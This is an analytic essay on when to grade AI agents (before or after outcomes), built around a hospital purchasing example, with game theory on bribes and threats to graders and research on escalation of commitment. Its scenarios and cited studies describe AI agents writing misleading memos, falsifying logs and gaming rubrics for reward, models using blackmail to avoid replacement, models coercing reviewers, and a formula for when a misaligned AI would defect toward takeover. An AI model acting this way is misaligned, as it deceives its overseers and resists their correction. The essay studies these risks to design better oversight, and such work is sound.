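Farquhar and colleagues discuss Liang and colleagues' work, describing sycophancy as a single-step problem and hindsight as a remedy for it. However, they expect hindsight to encourage multi-step schemes. For very capable future systems, they recommend grading before the outcome, together with other methods of preventing persuasion.

The hospital's figures show why both teams can be right. As before, purchases from A go well 80% of the time and purchases from B 60%, but a misleading memo convinces the reviewer that B's figure is 90%. A falsified log makes every purchase look successful.

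| What the agent does | Grade for the choice, day 0 | Average grade for the choice, day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest memo for A, honest log | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Misleading memo for B, honest log | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Honest memo for A, falsified log | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The misleading memo earns reward under early grading, as the falsified log does under late grading. MONA would also reward false log entries if the reviewer graded each entry as the agent wrote it and preferred entries that reported punctual deliveries, because the agent could then falsify an entry in a single step.

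The disagreement is largely about which problem developers can solve by other means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one step is easier to examine than a long sequence, and that developers can make the steps smaller until a grader can evaluate each one. They would also use scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. For example, a second AI might look for omissions in the memo.

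This argument is convincing for code that a grader can run, but less so for a long memo. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-argue elite debaters by writing long, fast replies, so a single step can contain a lot of persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain its action before the grader decides, and concede that this makes single-step gaming more likely. The hospital's memo poses the same problem because it both informs the reviewer and gives the agent its best opportunity to mislead her.

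The loan experiment also shows that grading by results can go wrong even when nobody falsifies any records. Under Liang and colleagues' theory, a message deserves credit when it leads someone to a decision that turns out better. By the researchers' score, the slanted summaries led to better decisions. A grader who sees the outcome can correct her false beliefs about what happened, but she can't learn from it that she is measuring the wrong thing.

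The hospital could combine the two kinds of grade by training the agent on day-0 approval and using the day-180 records only to decide whether to keep it. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could use tampering detectors to decide whether to release a system instead of to train it. The agent would get no reward for fooling the later check. Repeated rejections could still select for agents that hide problems, as Christiano warned, but probably more slowly, because each rejection would provide much less information than a training run.

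### Good plans that nobody foresees

Early grading can discourage good actions whose value the grader can't foresee, even when nobody tries to mislead the grader. In 2016, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players at first took for a blunder. The move, known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an AI trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because a human grader would not have approved of it in advance.

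Suppose the hospital's agent discovers that buying from three small firms in rotation works better than any single contract. The plan is worth 0.95, but it looks disorganised, so the reviewer gives it 0.4 on day 0. Training steers the agent back to firm A, which is worth 0.8, and the hospital never learns that the rotation was better, as it would have if the reviewer had graded the plan after seeing the results.

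AlphaGo's designers could trust a surprising strategy because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. When the measure of success is imperfect, a plan that scores very well but makes no sense to people may be a real discovery or a way of exploiting the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues don't expect people to be able to tell which. They therefore recommend MONA mainly for situations where the measured results are unreliable and mistakes would be serious. In 2025 they advised against using it for then-current systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

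An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy its grader. The paper proves that the agent does at least as well as an expert when the approval for each action correctly reflects how well things would go if that expert took over afterwards. It can do better because it chooses the best available action at every step, including actions the expert would not have thought of. People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. But the grader still has to see that the plan is good, and the proof assumes that her estimates are right.

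Christiano illustrates the resulting dilemma with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument people can't understand. They can accept the design and see whether it works, or reject it and give up many things the AI could do for them.

Graders could also judge the design by how similar ones have performed. Much human knowledge is like this, because people often know that something works long before they know why. Christiano has acknowledged that such reasoning can bring back the risks of hindsight even if graders never wait for the outcome of the action they are grading, and that forbidding it would make an AI less useful.

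At the hospital, the reviewer might give firm B a high grade on day 0 because last year's log shows no late deliveries. If the log was false, the falsehood affects that grade. Under MONA, last year's agent would have earned no credit for how its entries affected this year's grade, so training would not have taught it to falsify them for that purpose. But firm B would have had good reason to supply false delivery dates. The reviewer could limit her forecasts to records that neither the agent nor the firms can alter, but she would then have far fewer purchases to learn from.

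## Promises and threats that reach past the decision

Even if nobody can alter the delivery records, someone can still offer the reviewer a favour for a high grade or threaten her over a low one. The agent's developer has a reason to do so even after the hospital has bought the gloves, because it hopes to sell the agent to other hospitals. The hard part is convincing her that the developer will keep its word.

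### A discount for a good review

Suppose an honest grade is worth 1 to the reviewer, because she values doing her job properly, and an inflated grade is worth 0. An inflated grade would bring the developer 5 in extra sales. The developer promises her office a discount on next year's licence if she inflates the grade. The discount is worth 3 to her and costs the developer 2.

| Reviewer's grade | Developer's response | Value to the reviewer | Value to the developer |
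|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Owes nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Inflated | Gives the discount | 3 | 3 |
| Inflated | Withholds the discount | 0 | 5 |

Once the developer has the inflated grade, it keeps 5 by withholding the discount and 3 by giving it. If nothing binds the developer, it will withhold the discount. A reviewer who foresees this expects 0 from inflating the grade and 1 from grading honestly, and so grades honestly.

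The promise fails even though both of them would be better off if the developer could make it believable. Schelling (1980) observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that liability to lawsuits is useful to a company because it lets the company make promises that others will rely on. Suppose the developer signs a contract on day 0 that grants a rebate for any grade above 0.8, with a penalty of 4 for withholding it. Breaking the contract would leave the developer with 5 − 4 = 1, while keeping it would leave 3, so the developer will pay and the reviewer gains by inflating the grade. She doesn't have to be certain of payment. If she puts the chance of it at *q*, inflating is worth 3*q* to her, which is more than 1 whenever *q* exceeds one third.

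If the developer pays first, it now has to trust the reviewer. She already has her 3, so an honest grade brings her total to 4 and an inflated one leaves it at 3. The developer shouldn't pay unless it has some leverage over her.

These calculations depend on whether the payment comes before or after the grade and whether anything binds the person who acts second, not on the date of the glove purchase. Waiting until day 180 helps only against a firm that wants nothing except the glove contract, because such a firm wouldn't spend 2 on a grade that can no longer win the contract.

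### When the two will meet again

Few developers would put a bribe in a contract, and a court wouldn't enforce it. But the developer may still keep its promise if it wants another good grade later. Suppose the reviewer grades a purchase every six months, and a gain at the next review is worth *d* times as much to the developer as the same gain today. The discount factor *d* also reflects the chance that there will be a next review.

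If the developer always gives the discount, it earns 3 at every review, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + ... = 3/(1 − *d*). If it withholds the discount once, it earns 5, and the reviewer never believes it again. Giving the discount is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, or *d* ≥ 0.4. Because six months' interest is small, *d* is roughly the chance that the two will deal with each other again, so the promise becomes credible once that chance reaches about 40%. If an inflated grade is worth *V* instead of 5, the threshold is 2/*V*, so a developer's promises are more believable when it gains more from good grades.

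This breaks down if both sides know which review will be the last. The developer won't pay after that one, so the reviewer will grade it honestly, which removes the reason to pay after the review before it, and so on back to the first. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a way around the problem. In its example, two people play a game in which either can gain 20 by betraying the other, then a second game in which friendliness and hostility are both stable, and hostility leaves each of them 30 worse off. If each expects betrayal to lead to hostility in the second game, both behave well in the first as long as 30*d* is more than 20, which means *d* is more than two thirds. The developer and the reviewer could similarly end their dealings with a joint project that goes well only if they are on good terms.

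Repeated dealings make a corrupt arrangement possible but not inevitable. If the reviewer never believes promises to reward inflated grades, the developer has no reason to keep one, so honest grading is stable too. Schelling points out that people can stake their reputation on a promise only if others can see whether they keep it. The developer can hardly tell other hospitals about this one, so it has to rely on its reputation with this reviewer, and the hospital could weaken the promise by assigning someone else to the next review.

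### Threats

Now suppose the developer threatens to slow its technical support if the grade is honest. Slower support would leave the reviewer 3 worse off and the developer 2 worse off. Once she has given an honest grade, the developer would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A developer that hasn't bound itself to carry it out therefore won't, and she can ignore the threat. If the developer has bound itself, an honest grade is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her and an inflated one 0, so she inflates the grade.

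The developer loses 2 every time a promise works but loses something on a threat only when the threat fails, so threats are easier to sustain. If the reviewer defies a threat, the developer can punish her, losing 2 now to keep its threats credible and collect 5 at each later review, or it can do nothing and lose its influence over her. Punishing her is worthwhile when 5*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which requires a *d* of only about 0.29. A successful threat also leaves no payment for an auditor to find.

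Schelling adds that a series of small threats can be more believable than a large one, because the threatener can carry out the first few at little loss to show that they would carry out the rest. Late grading gives the developer time to do this. For example, the developer could answer support calls a little more slowly after every critical remark the reviewer makes between day 0 and day 180.

Some of the protections Schelling describes would suit graders. Many universities forbid instructors to change a course grade once they have recorded it, so a student gains nothing by threatening them afterwards. The hospital could adopt the same rule, but the developer could still make a threat on day 100 about the grade due on day 180. A secret ballot also protects against bribes and threats made before the vote, because a voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote or easily be forced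 to change it. If five reviewers graded each purchase and the hospital published only the average, the developer couldn't tell who had cooperated. It could still promise all five a discount for a high average, as Schelling's vote-buyer pays if his candidate wins, but each reviewer would control only a fifth of the result.

Schelling also notes that extortion often has to be attached to an ordinary negotiation. The hospital could therefore have one person grade the agent and another negotiate the licence, and forbid the negotiator from discussing grades.

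### Rubrics fixed before the outcome

A grader's threats can also lack credibility. Suppose the hospital warns on day 0 that it will grade late deliveries harshly. The developer could prevent most delays by spending 2 on improving the agent. A harsh grade would cost the developer 5 in lost sales, but the hospital would also lose 1 arguing with the developer about the grade. On day 180 a harsh grade can't make the gloves arrive sooner, so the hospital saves 1 by being lenient, and a developer that expects this won't spend the 2.

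Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government will then want to protect them with dams, and because people expect this, they build. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government may do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best action at each moment.

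The hospital could likewise fix its rubric on day 0, for example with a deduction of 0.1 for every 2% of deliveries that arrive late, and give the reviewer no power to waive the deduction. It has less need to do so if it trains the agent on the grades, because a harsh grade then improves the next version, which gives the hospital its own reason to be strict. The need is greater when the grade only assigns blame or settles a payment.

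A fixed rubric also gives the reviewer less control over the score. If the score follows mechanically from the records, she can't inflate it, so neither the discount nor the threat is any use. Schelling describes the same advantage in governments that negotiate under a law they can't change in time, since their negotiators can't concede even if they want to. But he also warns that a contractual commitment tends to "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". The developer may instead press whoever writes the rubric on day 0 or whoever keeps the records.

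Anyone who knows the rubric can also exploit its wording. If the rubric measures the share of deliveries that arrive on time, and the hospital needs 1,000 boxes of gloves, the agent could arrange nine on-time deliveries of 20 boxes each and one late delivery of 820. It would score 90% even though 82% of the gloves arrived late. A model in training can find such gaps without reading the rubric, as Composer did with its broken commands.

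Schelling explains that rules often have this weakness because people can enforce an agreement only on things they can observe. Employers therefore pay salesmen for sales instead of effort, and cities reward police for crime statistics instead of attention to duty. A vaguer rubric would be harder to game, but it would give the reviewer back the discretion that the developer wants to buy. The hospital could limit both gaming and discretion to some extent by fixing the rules on day 0 and drawing lots on day 180 to decide which boxes to inspect. This would make it harder to prepare a few deliveries for show, but it wouldn't help if the rubric measured the wrong thing.

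### Rewards promised to AI systems

Some researchers have proposed making promises to AI systems and settling them later. They worry about AIs whose goals conflict with their developers' and which might sabotage safety research in ways that nobody can yet detect. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests offering such an AI a donation to a foundation that would serve its interests, in exchange for admitting its aims and working honestly. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking the AI's stored records to see whether it had kept its side of the deal. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a similar deal in which AIs are safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and are paid later if people can verify that they were.

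These promises and threats are grades given after a very long delay, and as usual, the reason for waiting is that the evidence will be better. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* explains why ordinary training rewards can't replace them. Training can reward only what graders can detect at the time. Rewarding a model for confessing to bad aims would also teach it to confess whether or not it had them.

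The proposal sets out when a misaligned AI would gain by cooperating:

C × w > (T − C) × p

C is the value of the compensation to the AI, and T is the value it puts on a takeover by AIs. The probability that humans stay in control is w, and p is the probability that this AI's defection would change that. Suppose T is 100, C is 10, w is 0.5 and p is 0.01. Cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 0.9, so the AI cooperates. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will compensate it, the expected value of C falls to 1. Defecting is then worth 0.99 and cooperating 0.5, so the AI defects. With these figures, it cooperates only if it puts the chance of compensation at about 20% or more. If p is 0.1, the AI defects even if it is certain of being compensated, since defecting is worth 9 and cooperating 5. The offer therefore works best on AIs that couldn't do much damage alone.

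The AI is in the same position as the reviewer who must give her grade before the developer pays. By the time payment is due, people already have what they wanted. The AI isn't a legal person, so it can't sue them, and it may not remember the agreement. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that an AI has trouble knowing whether an offer is genuine because people have so much control over it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that developers can train false beliefs into a model, that other people may seize whatever it earns, and that a company has no authority to promise resources on behalf of future governments.

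Redwood Research hopes to reduce these doubts with independent trustees, money set aside in advance and a record of keeping smaller promises. It also wants developers to agree on a signal that only they can send and never to lie to an AI when they use it. The *Taxonomy* emphasizes deals that both sides can complete soon, with payments that the AI can verify and people can't take back. This approach seems sounder when people can check the evidence immediately, such as a demonstration of how a model had been hiding its abilities. But a quick deal ends before people can check whether a model refrained from subtle sabotage. Waiting makes that easier to verify, though it also makes the promise of payment harder to believe.

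How much the AI cares about the future and about risk also matters. Redwood Research concedes that deferred payment won't motivate an AI that strongly prefers to have resources now. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training models to prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. Such an AI would more readily accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion, but it would still have to think the payment was likely.

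### What models do with threats and inducements

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment tests are the best-known evidence that models sometimes make threats unprompted. In fictional company settings, some models used blackmail to stop people from replacing them. These models were trying to change a decision that people had not yet carried out, so the tests show that some models are willing to use pressure, but not that they try to influence a grade given after an action's consequences.

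Models can also reason about whether others will believe them. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. While the stakes were low, Claude built credibility by doing what it had signalled, but it went further than it had signalled once the conflict turned nuclear. A reviewer who trusted an agent because it had kept several small promises would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

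In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly tested threats against a reviewer, although both parties were AI models. One model asked another to approve a flawed request, such as a program with a security hole, and the reviewing model checked it against written rules. The researchers told the requesting model to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could penalize the reviewer or put a named person at risk.

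| Instruction to the requesting model | Increase in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 5.7 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of influence, because the instructed models could keep trying after a rejection and the comparison group could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every coercion run, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. The reviewing model named the coercion in 80% of its rejections after a threat, and it never gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. The reviewer had not yet made its decision when it was threatened. It also had no career or budget to lose, so a human reviewer might be easier to frighten.

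*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) is the closest test of a late grader. Nine models each acted as assistant to a human auditor and estimated an amount in a company's year-end accounts, such as a reserve for warranty claims. After a model gave its estimate, someone called the estimate too high or too low without giving evidence. In some runs, the auditor's superior added that the auditor had a good chance of promotion if she did well on this job, or the client's finance chief mentioned a future vacancy at the client. In the comparison runs, they instead added an irrelevant remark about a meeting or an office move.

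The hints made the models less likely to change their estimates as requested. They did so in 52 of 1,484 runs with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with an irrelevant remark. When the client hinted at a job, most models instead referred the matter to someone more senior. This happened in 611 of 742 runs, compared with 40 of 742 after the client's irrelevant remark. When the superior hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models reported it in 72% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. A plain request could be more effective than an inducement. Gemma 4 31B gave a lower estimate in all 38 runs in which the superior simply asked for one.

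This is encouraging for hospitals that might use a model as a reviewer, but it tests only part of the commitment game. The job or promotion would have gone to the auditor, so the model had nothing to gain. The hints were also vague and bound nobody, and the models had no history with the people hinting. Wang found no earlier study in which someone who disputes a model's judgment offers an inducement to the person it works for. No study appears to have tested promises or threats aimed at people or models that grade an AI's action after seeing its consequences, so we don't know whether a binding promise, or the prospect of further dealings, would sway such a grader as the game predicts.

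## Graders who are already committed to a decision

The hospital's reviewer may lean towards a grade even if no outsider has promised or threatened anything. Suppose she argued for firm A in a meeting on day 0 and signed the order. On day 180, a low grade for the agent's choice would also be a low grade for her own. She can avoid giving a low grade by blaming the late deliveries on bad luck, or by asking only the surgeons who like the gloves.

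Psychologists call the general tendency escalation of commitment. People put more into a failing course of action when they chose it themselves.

### Money for a failing division

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic demonstration. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling income. Half chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would receive $10 million. The other half learned that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division did either better or worse than the other. They then divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students in the other three conditions gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million on average.

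Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran it with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Participants gave more to the division that was doing well, whoever had chosen it. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

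However, Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because Staw's hypothesis didn't mention it and because writing might also help people remember the choice. If people escalate to defend reasons they have put on record, the replication removed the cause of the escalation. A reviewer who signs a written evaluation is closer to Staw's students than to the Polish participants.

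Earlier replications found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in marketing, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility seems to cause escalation in some conditions, but researchers don't yet know which.

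### Rating people one has hired

Experiments on hiring are closer to grading, and their results have been more consistent. In 1982, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman had participants play a vice president of a retail company. Some chose which of three candidates to promote to store manager, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Both groups then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. Those who had chosen the manager recommended larger pay rises, rated the manager's potential more highly and forecast higher sales than those who had not.

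Schoorman followed this up in 1988 with a study of real supervisors in a large public organisation. They gave higher ratings to employees they had helped to hire and had wanted than to employees they had no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to people hired against their advice, though this difference was smaller. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, point out that neither study had an outside standard to check the ratings against. Schoorman's supervisors may have been good at spotting people who would do well, and then their high ratings would have been correct.

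Angelovski and colleagues added the missing standard, independent grades of the same work. Each manager in their experiment read six applicants' answers to a ten-question personality test and recommended one for hiring. The manager was then given three employees: the recommended applicant, one the manager had passed over, and one the manager had no say in hiring. Each employee answered two open questions about a business case, and the manager graded the answers from 0 to 100, knowing who had written them. Three outside graders experienced in marking such work scored the same answers without knowing how anyone had been hired. The difference between the manager's grades and theirs measured the manager's bias.

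In all four versions of the experiment, managers overrated the person they had chosen or underrated the one they had passed over, although they had based the choice on ten questionnaire answers. This bias appeared even in a version where managers lost money for every point by which their grades differed from the outsiders'. Material incentives and first-hand experience of the task made managers stricter with both employees, so the bias shifted from overrating the chosen employee to underrating the other. Managers who did well on the task themselves were more biased, perhaps because they were more confident in their choice.

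If the same holds at the hospital, neither knowing a lot about gloves nor a bonus for accuracy will stop the reviewer's earlier decision from influencing her judgment.

### How an early signature lets persuasion back in

Commitment also weakens late grading's protection against persuasion. When the reviewer scored only the result, a purchase from B earned 0.6 on average whatever the memo said, so the agent gained nothing by leaving out B's late deliveries. Suppose instead that she records on day 0 whether she agrees with the choice, and on day 180 adds 0.1 to the grade of any choice she agreed with. She disagrees with choosing B if the memo is honest, so the purchase still earns 0.6, but a misleading memo gets her to agree, which raises the grade to 0.7. Training then reinforces the omission, even though she has seen every delivery record by the time she grades.

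Firm A would still earn more, because its purchases go well 80% of the time. But an honest memo for A may win only her lukewarm agreement, which doesn't affect the later grade, while an exaggerated memo for B wins her enthusiastic support. If that support raises the grade on day 180 by more than 0.2, training favours B.

This complicates using day-0 approval to train the agent and day-180 records to decide whether to keep it. If the same person does both, she has to defend her day-0 approval when she reviews the records on day 180.

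### Learning too late that one must explain

Research on accountability suggests that making the reviewer justify her grade to someone helps only if she knows about it early enough. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock had people read evidence from a murder case, varying whether the evidence for or against the defendant came first. People who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify it were just as swayed by the order. People who knew before reading did not show this bias.

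Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the many studies of this kind in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). People who expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know tend to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, because they can't tell which objections will come. If they know what the audience thinks, they can just agree with it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The useful kind, which he called "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience", also requires that people respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they said before.

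Before the reviewer opens the bids, the hospital should therefore tell her that someone will question her about her grade. If it announces this on day 170, she will probably use the remaining ten days to build a case for A. The questioner should also not tell her which grade the hospital's board wants.

A reviewer may also have a sensible reason to stand by her earlier view. In experiments with 3,888 people, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that people trust decision-makers more when they stick with a failing course of action. Their paper, *Staying the Course*, describes such decision-makers in its subtitle as "trusted and trustworthy". A reviewer who reverses her own grade may look unreliable to colleagues, and telling her about escalation of commitment won't remove that reason to keep the grade.

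### Rules issued first and discussed afterwards

American administrative law has long dealt with a similar problem. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. It can skip these steps when it has good cause, such as an emergency. Agencies that do so often issue an interim final rule, which usually takes effect immediately, and invite comments afterwards, so they judge objections to a decision they have already made.

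Some courts have refused to accept late comments as a substitute for early ones. In 1979, a federal appeals court reasoned that an agency is more likely to seriously consider alternatives early on. It added that an agency could otherwise ignore the law, invite comments later and republish the same rule before any court could act.

Hickman and Thomson (2016), in *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, give several reasons to expect an agency to have a closed mind once its rule is in force, including bureaucratic inertia, a preference for whatever already exists, and confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. The agency also hears fewer objections, because people who expect it to ignore them may not bother to write. They also report an anecdote from a Treasury official, who said the department puts much more work into temporary regulations than into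 proposed ones because the temporary ones are binding.

In *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Seidenfeld (2023) doubts that the order matters so much. An agency has already settled on a basic approach when it publishes a proposal, so confirmation bias can begin then. Whether an interim rule makes the bias worse depends on its cause. If officials dislike hearing that their own idea is wrong, a proposal is enough to trigger it. If they dislike redoing work, the bias grows with the work they have put in, and the Treasury anecdote suggests that an interim rule would make this kind worse.

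Seidenfeld also sees an advantage in late comments, because people who have complied with a rule can describe problems that nobody foresaw. Similarly, the surgeons know more about the gloves after wearing them for six months.

For years, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. took a middle course and accepted a rule if the agency could show that it had kept an open mind about late comments. The court looked at whether the agency had changed the rule and discussed the comments carefully. Hickman and Thomson, like Seidenfeld, note that an agency can fake this. It can answer every objection at length and alter a few details without ever considering a change to the part it cares about. In 2020, the Supreme Court declined to apply the test and upheld final rules that were almost identical to the interim ones.

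The two articles propose different remedies. Hickman and Thomson want courts to presume such rules invalid unless the agency shows otherwise, partly by explaining why it skipped early comments. Seidenfeld objects that striking down the rule sends it back to the same officials, who are as committed as before and can adopt it again. He wants courts to check closely whether the agency's reasons stand up to the opposing evidence in the comments, and not simply defer to the agency where the facts are uncertain. Explicit instructions to consider alternatives are known to reduce confirmation bias.

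His argument seems stronger for graders too. The hospital can't observe whether the reviewer has an open mind, but it can require her to answer each of the surgeons' complaints in writing and let someone else overrule her if her answers are poor.

### What 51 revised rules can show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published no prior proposal for about 35% of the 568 major rules they issued from 2003 through 2010. In a sample of 123 such rules, agencies had invited comments after issuing 77 of them, and for 51 of those they issued a new final rule that responded to the comments, often with changes.

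Two thirds of the rules that agencies opened to late comments led to a new final rule. This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that agencies never reconsider a rule once it is in force.

But the count doesn't show how open-minded the agencies were. It doesn't measure how much the rules changed, and an agency that wants to satisfy a court has a reason to make small concessions. Agencies also chose which rules to open to comment, and the 46 of 123 they left out may have been the ones they were least willing to change. Most importantly, the count has no comparison group. To measure the effect of the delay, one would have to know how much the same comments would have changed the rules if they had arrived earlier.

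The other 26 rules are just as hard to interpret. An agency that left a rule unchanged may have ignored the comments, or the rule may already have been right. The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments* reports that agencies neither answered the comments on these rules nor changed the rules, which GAO called a missed opportunity. One regulation under the 2010 healthcare law drew more than 4,600 comments and no reply. The Hill's *Study* reports officials' explanation that 4,100 of those comments concerned a single aspect of the rule, and that the comments had informed later guidance.

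A hospital that counted how often its reviewer revises her early grades would have the same problem. Suppose the delivery records justify lowering her grade for A by 0.3, and she lowers it by 0.05. If she made revisions this small for two purchases out of three, her revision rate would match the agencies', but she would still be defending most of her original judgment. The hospital would need to compare the size of her revisions with the size of those made by someone who had no part in the purchase, as Angelovski and colleagues did with their outside graders.

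### Decisions that are costly to undo

A grader can also stick to an earlier decision without any bias, because the decision has changed what is worth doing. In Seidenfeld's example, an agency requires factories to install a technology that would prevent $3 billion of harm from air pollution a year and cost $2 billion. It then learns of another that would prevent $5 billion of harm and cost $3 billion. If it had known of both at the start, it would have chosen the second, for a net benefit of $2 billion instead of $1 billion. But the two technologies share no equipment, and the money spent on the first is gone. Switching would now cost $3 billion a year to prevent another $2 billion of harm, so even an open-minded agency would keep the worse technology.

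Waiting for the best rule can also be a bigger mistake than adopting a worse one sooner. In Seidenfeld's other version, the technologies prevent $50 billion and $52 billion of harm a year and cost the same as before. If finding the better one takes an extra year, the delay loses $48 billion in net benefits. The better rule yields only $1 billion more a year than the worse one, so making up that loss would take 48 years.

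Congress moved the review of large US mergers earlier because completed mergers are hard to undo. The government used to challenge most mergers after they had closed, when the companies had already combined their factories, staff and customer lists. In 1957, it sued over El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company. It won in the Supreme Court in 1964, but El Paso didn't complete the separation until 1974. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning large mergers to notify the government first and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. Officials have less evidence at that stage, because they have to predict whether prices will rise instead of observing it, but they can still act on their conclusions.

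Environmental law requires early review for a reason closer to Staw's. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them. In *Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983), a case about selling offshore oil leases, the appeals court judge Stephen Breyer thought a sale should wait for an adequate study, even though nobody would drill for some time. His reason was that a large bureaucracy that has committed itself is unlikely to change its decision, even if a court later orders it to decide again with a better study. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), he compared the problem to stopping a steamroller.

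Another appeals court applied similar reasoning in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000). Federal officials had signed an agreement to support the Makah tribe's plan to hunt whales before they assessed the environmental effects. The court found that the assessment had come too late to be objective and ordered a new one.

By day 180, the hospital may have trained staff to use the agent and connected it to the stockroom's software, so replacing the agent would be expensive even if the reviewer gave it a low grade. She may know this and see little point in a low grade that would only embarrass people. A short trial on one ward would make a late grade easier to act on.

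### A developer reviews its own release

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic ChatGPT update despite some testers' misgivings, so it had a decision to defend when it later judged the release. Yet it began to withdraw the update within days, and in its second public account it said the launch was the wrong decision.

The case shows that a developer can reverse a decision quickly, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Users were posting embarrassing examples in public, and the company could easily restore the previous version. An agent that steered hospitals to slightly overpriced suppliers would not cause such an outcry, and a developer that had spent a year building products on it would lose much more by withdrawing it.

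OpenAI also wrote both accounts of what went wrong, and the testers' misgivings appeared only in the second, a few days after the first. The company deserves credit for disclosing them, since it didn't have to and doing so made its decision look worse. But outsiders can't tell what a reviewer less committed to the decision would have added.

The changes OpenAI announced mostly applied before a launch. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the measurements looked good. This lets testers affect the decision before the company has a launch to defend.

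### What separate reviewers gain and lose

The hospital could give the day-180 review to someone who had no part in the purchase. The hiring experiments support this, since participants who inherited a predecessor's choice judged it less generously. But separation doesn't always work. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists mixed results for a 2022 paper on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

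Commitment can also spread to people who made no decision. In three of the four versions of Angelovski and colleagues' experiment, employees who were already working for the manager favoured the colleague he had recommended and marked down the one he had passed over. They gave more weight to his choice than to their own reading of the answers. Białek and colleagues mention a study in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had spent time and money baking it, but Białek and colleagues' own results showed nothing similar. A new reviewer should therefore not learn which firm her colleague supported until she has given her grade. This is difficult in a small purchasing office but easier when the reviewer is a model, because the hospital can leave the earlier grade out of the prompt.

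A separate reviewer also knows less. The outside graders in the experiment needed only two written answers, but a hospital purchase has a longer history. The first reviewer may remember that a ward asked for one of the late deliveries to be postponed, or that firm A warned her about a shortage by phone. A newcomer would hold both problems against the agent. If the newcomer asks the first reviewer for the background, she gets it from the person with the most to defend, who can choose what to tell her.

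Developers face the same trade-off. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, so neither was judging a launch it had approved. In its account, OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own models far better. A tester who knows a model well can tell a real fault from a quirk of the test and knows where earlier versions failed.

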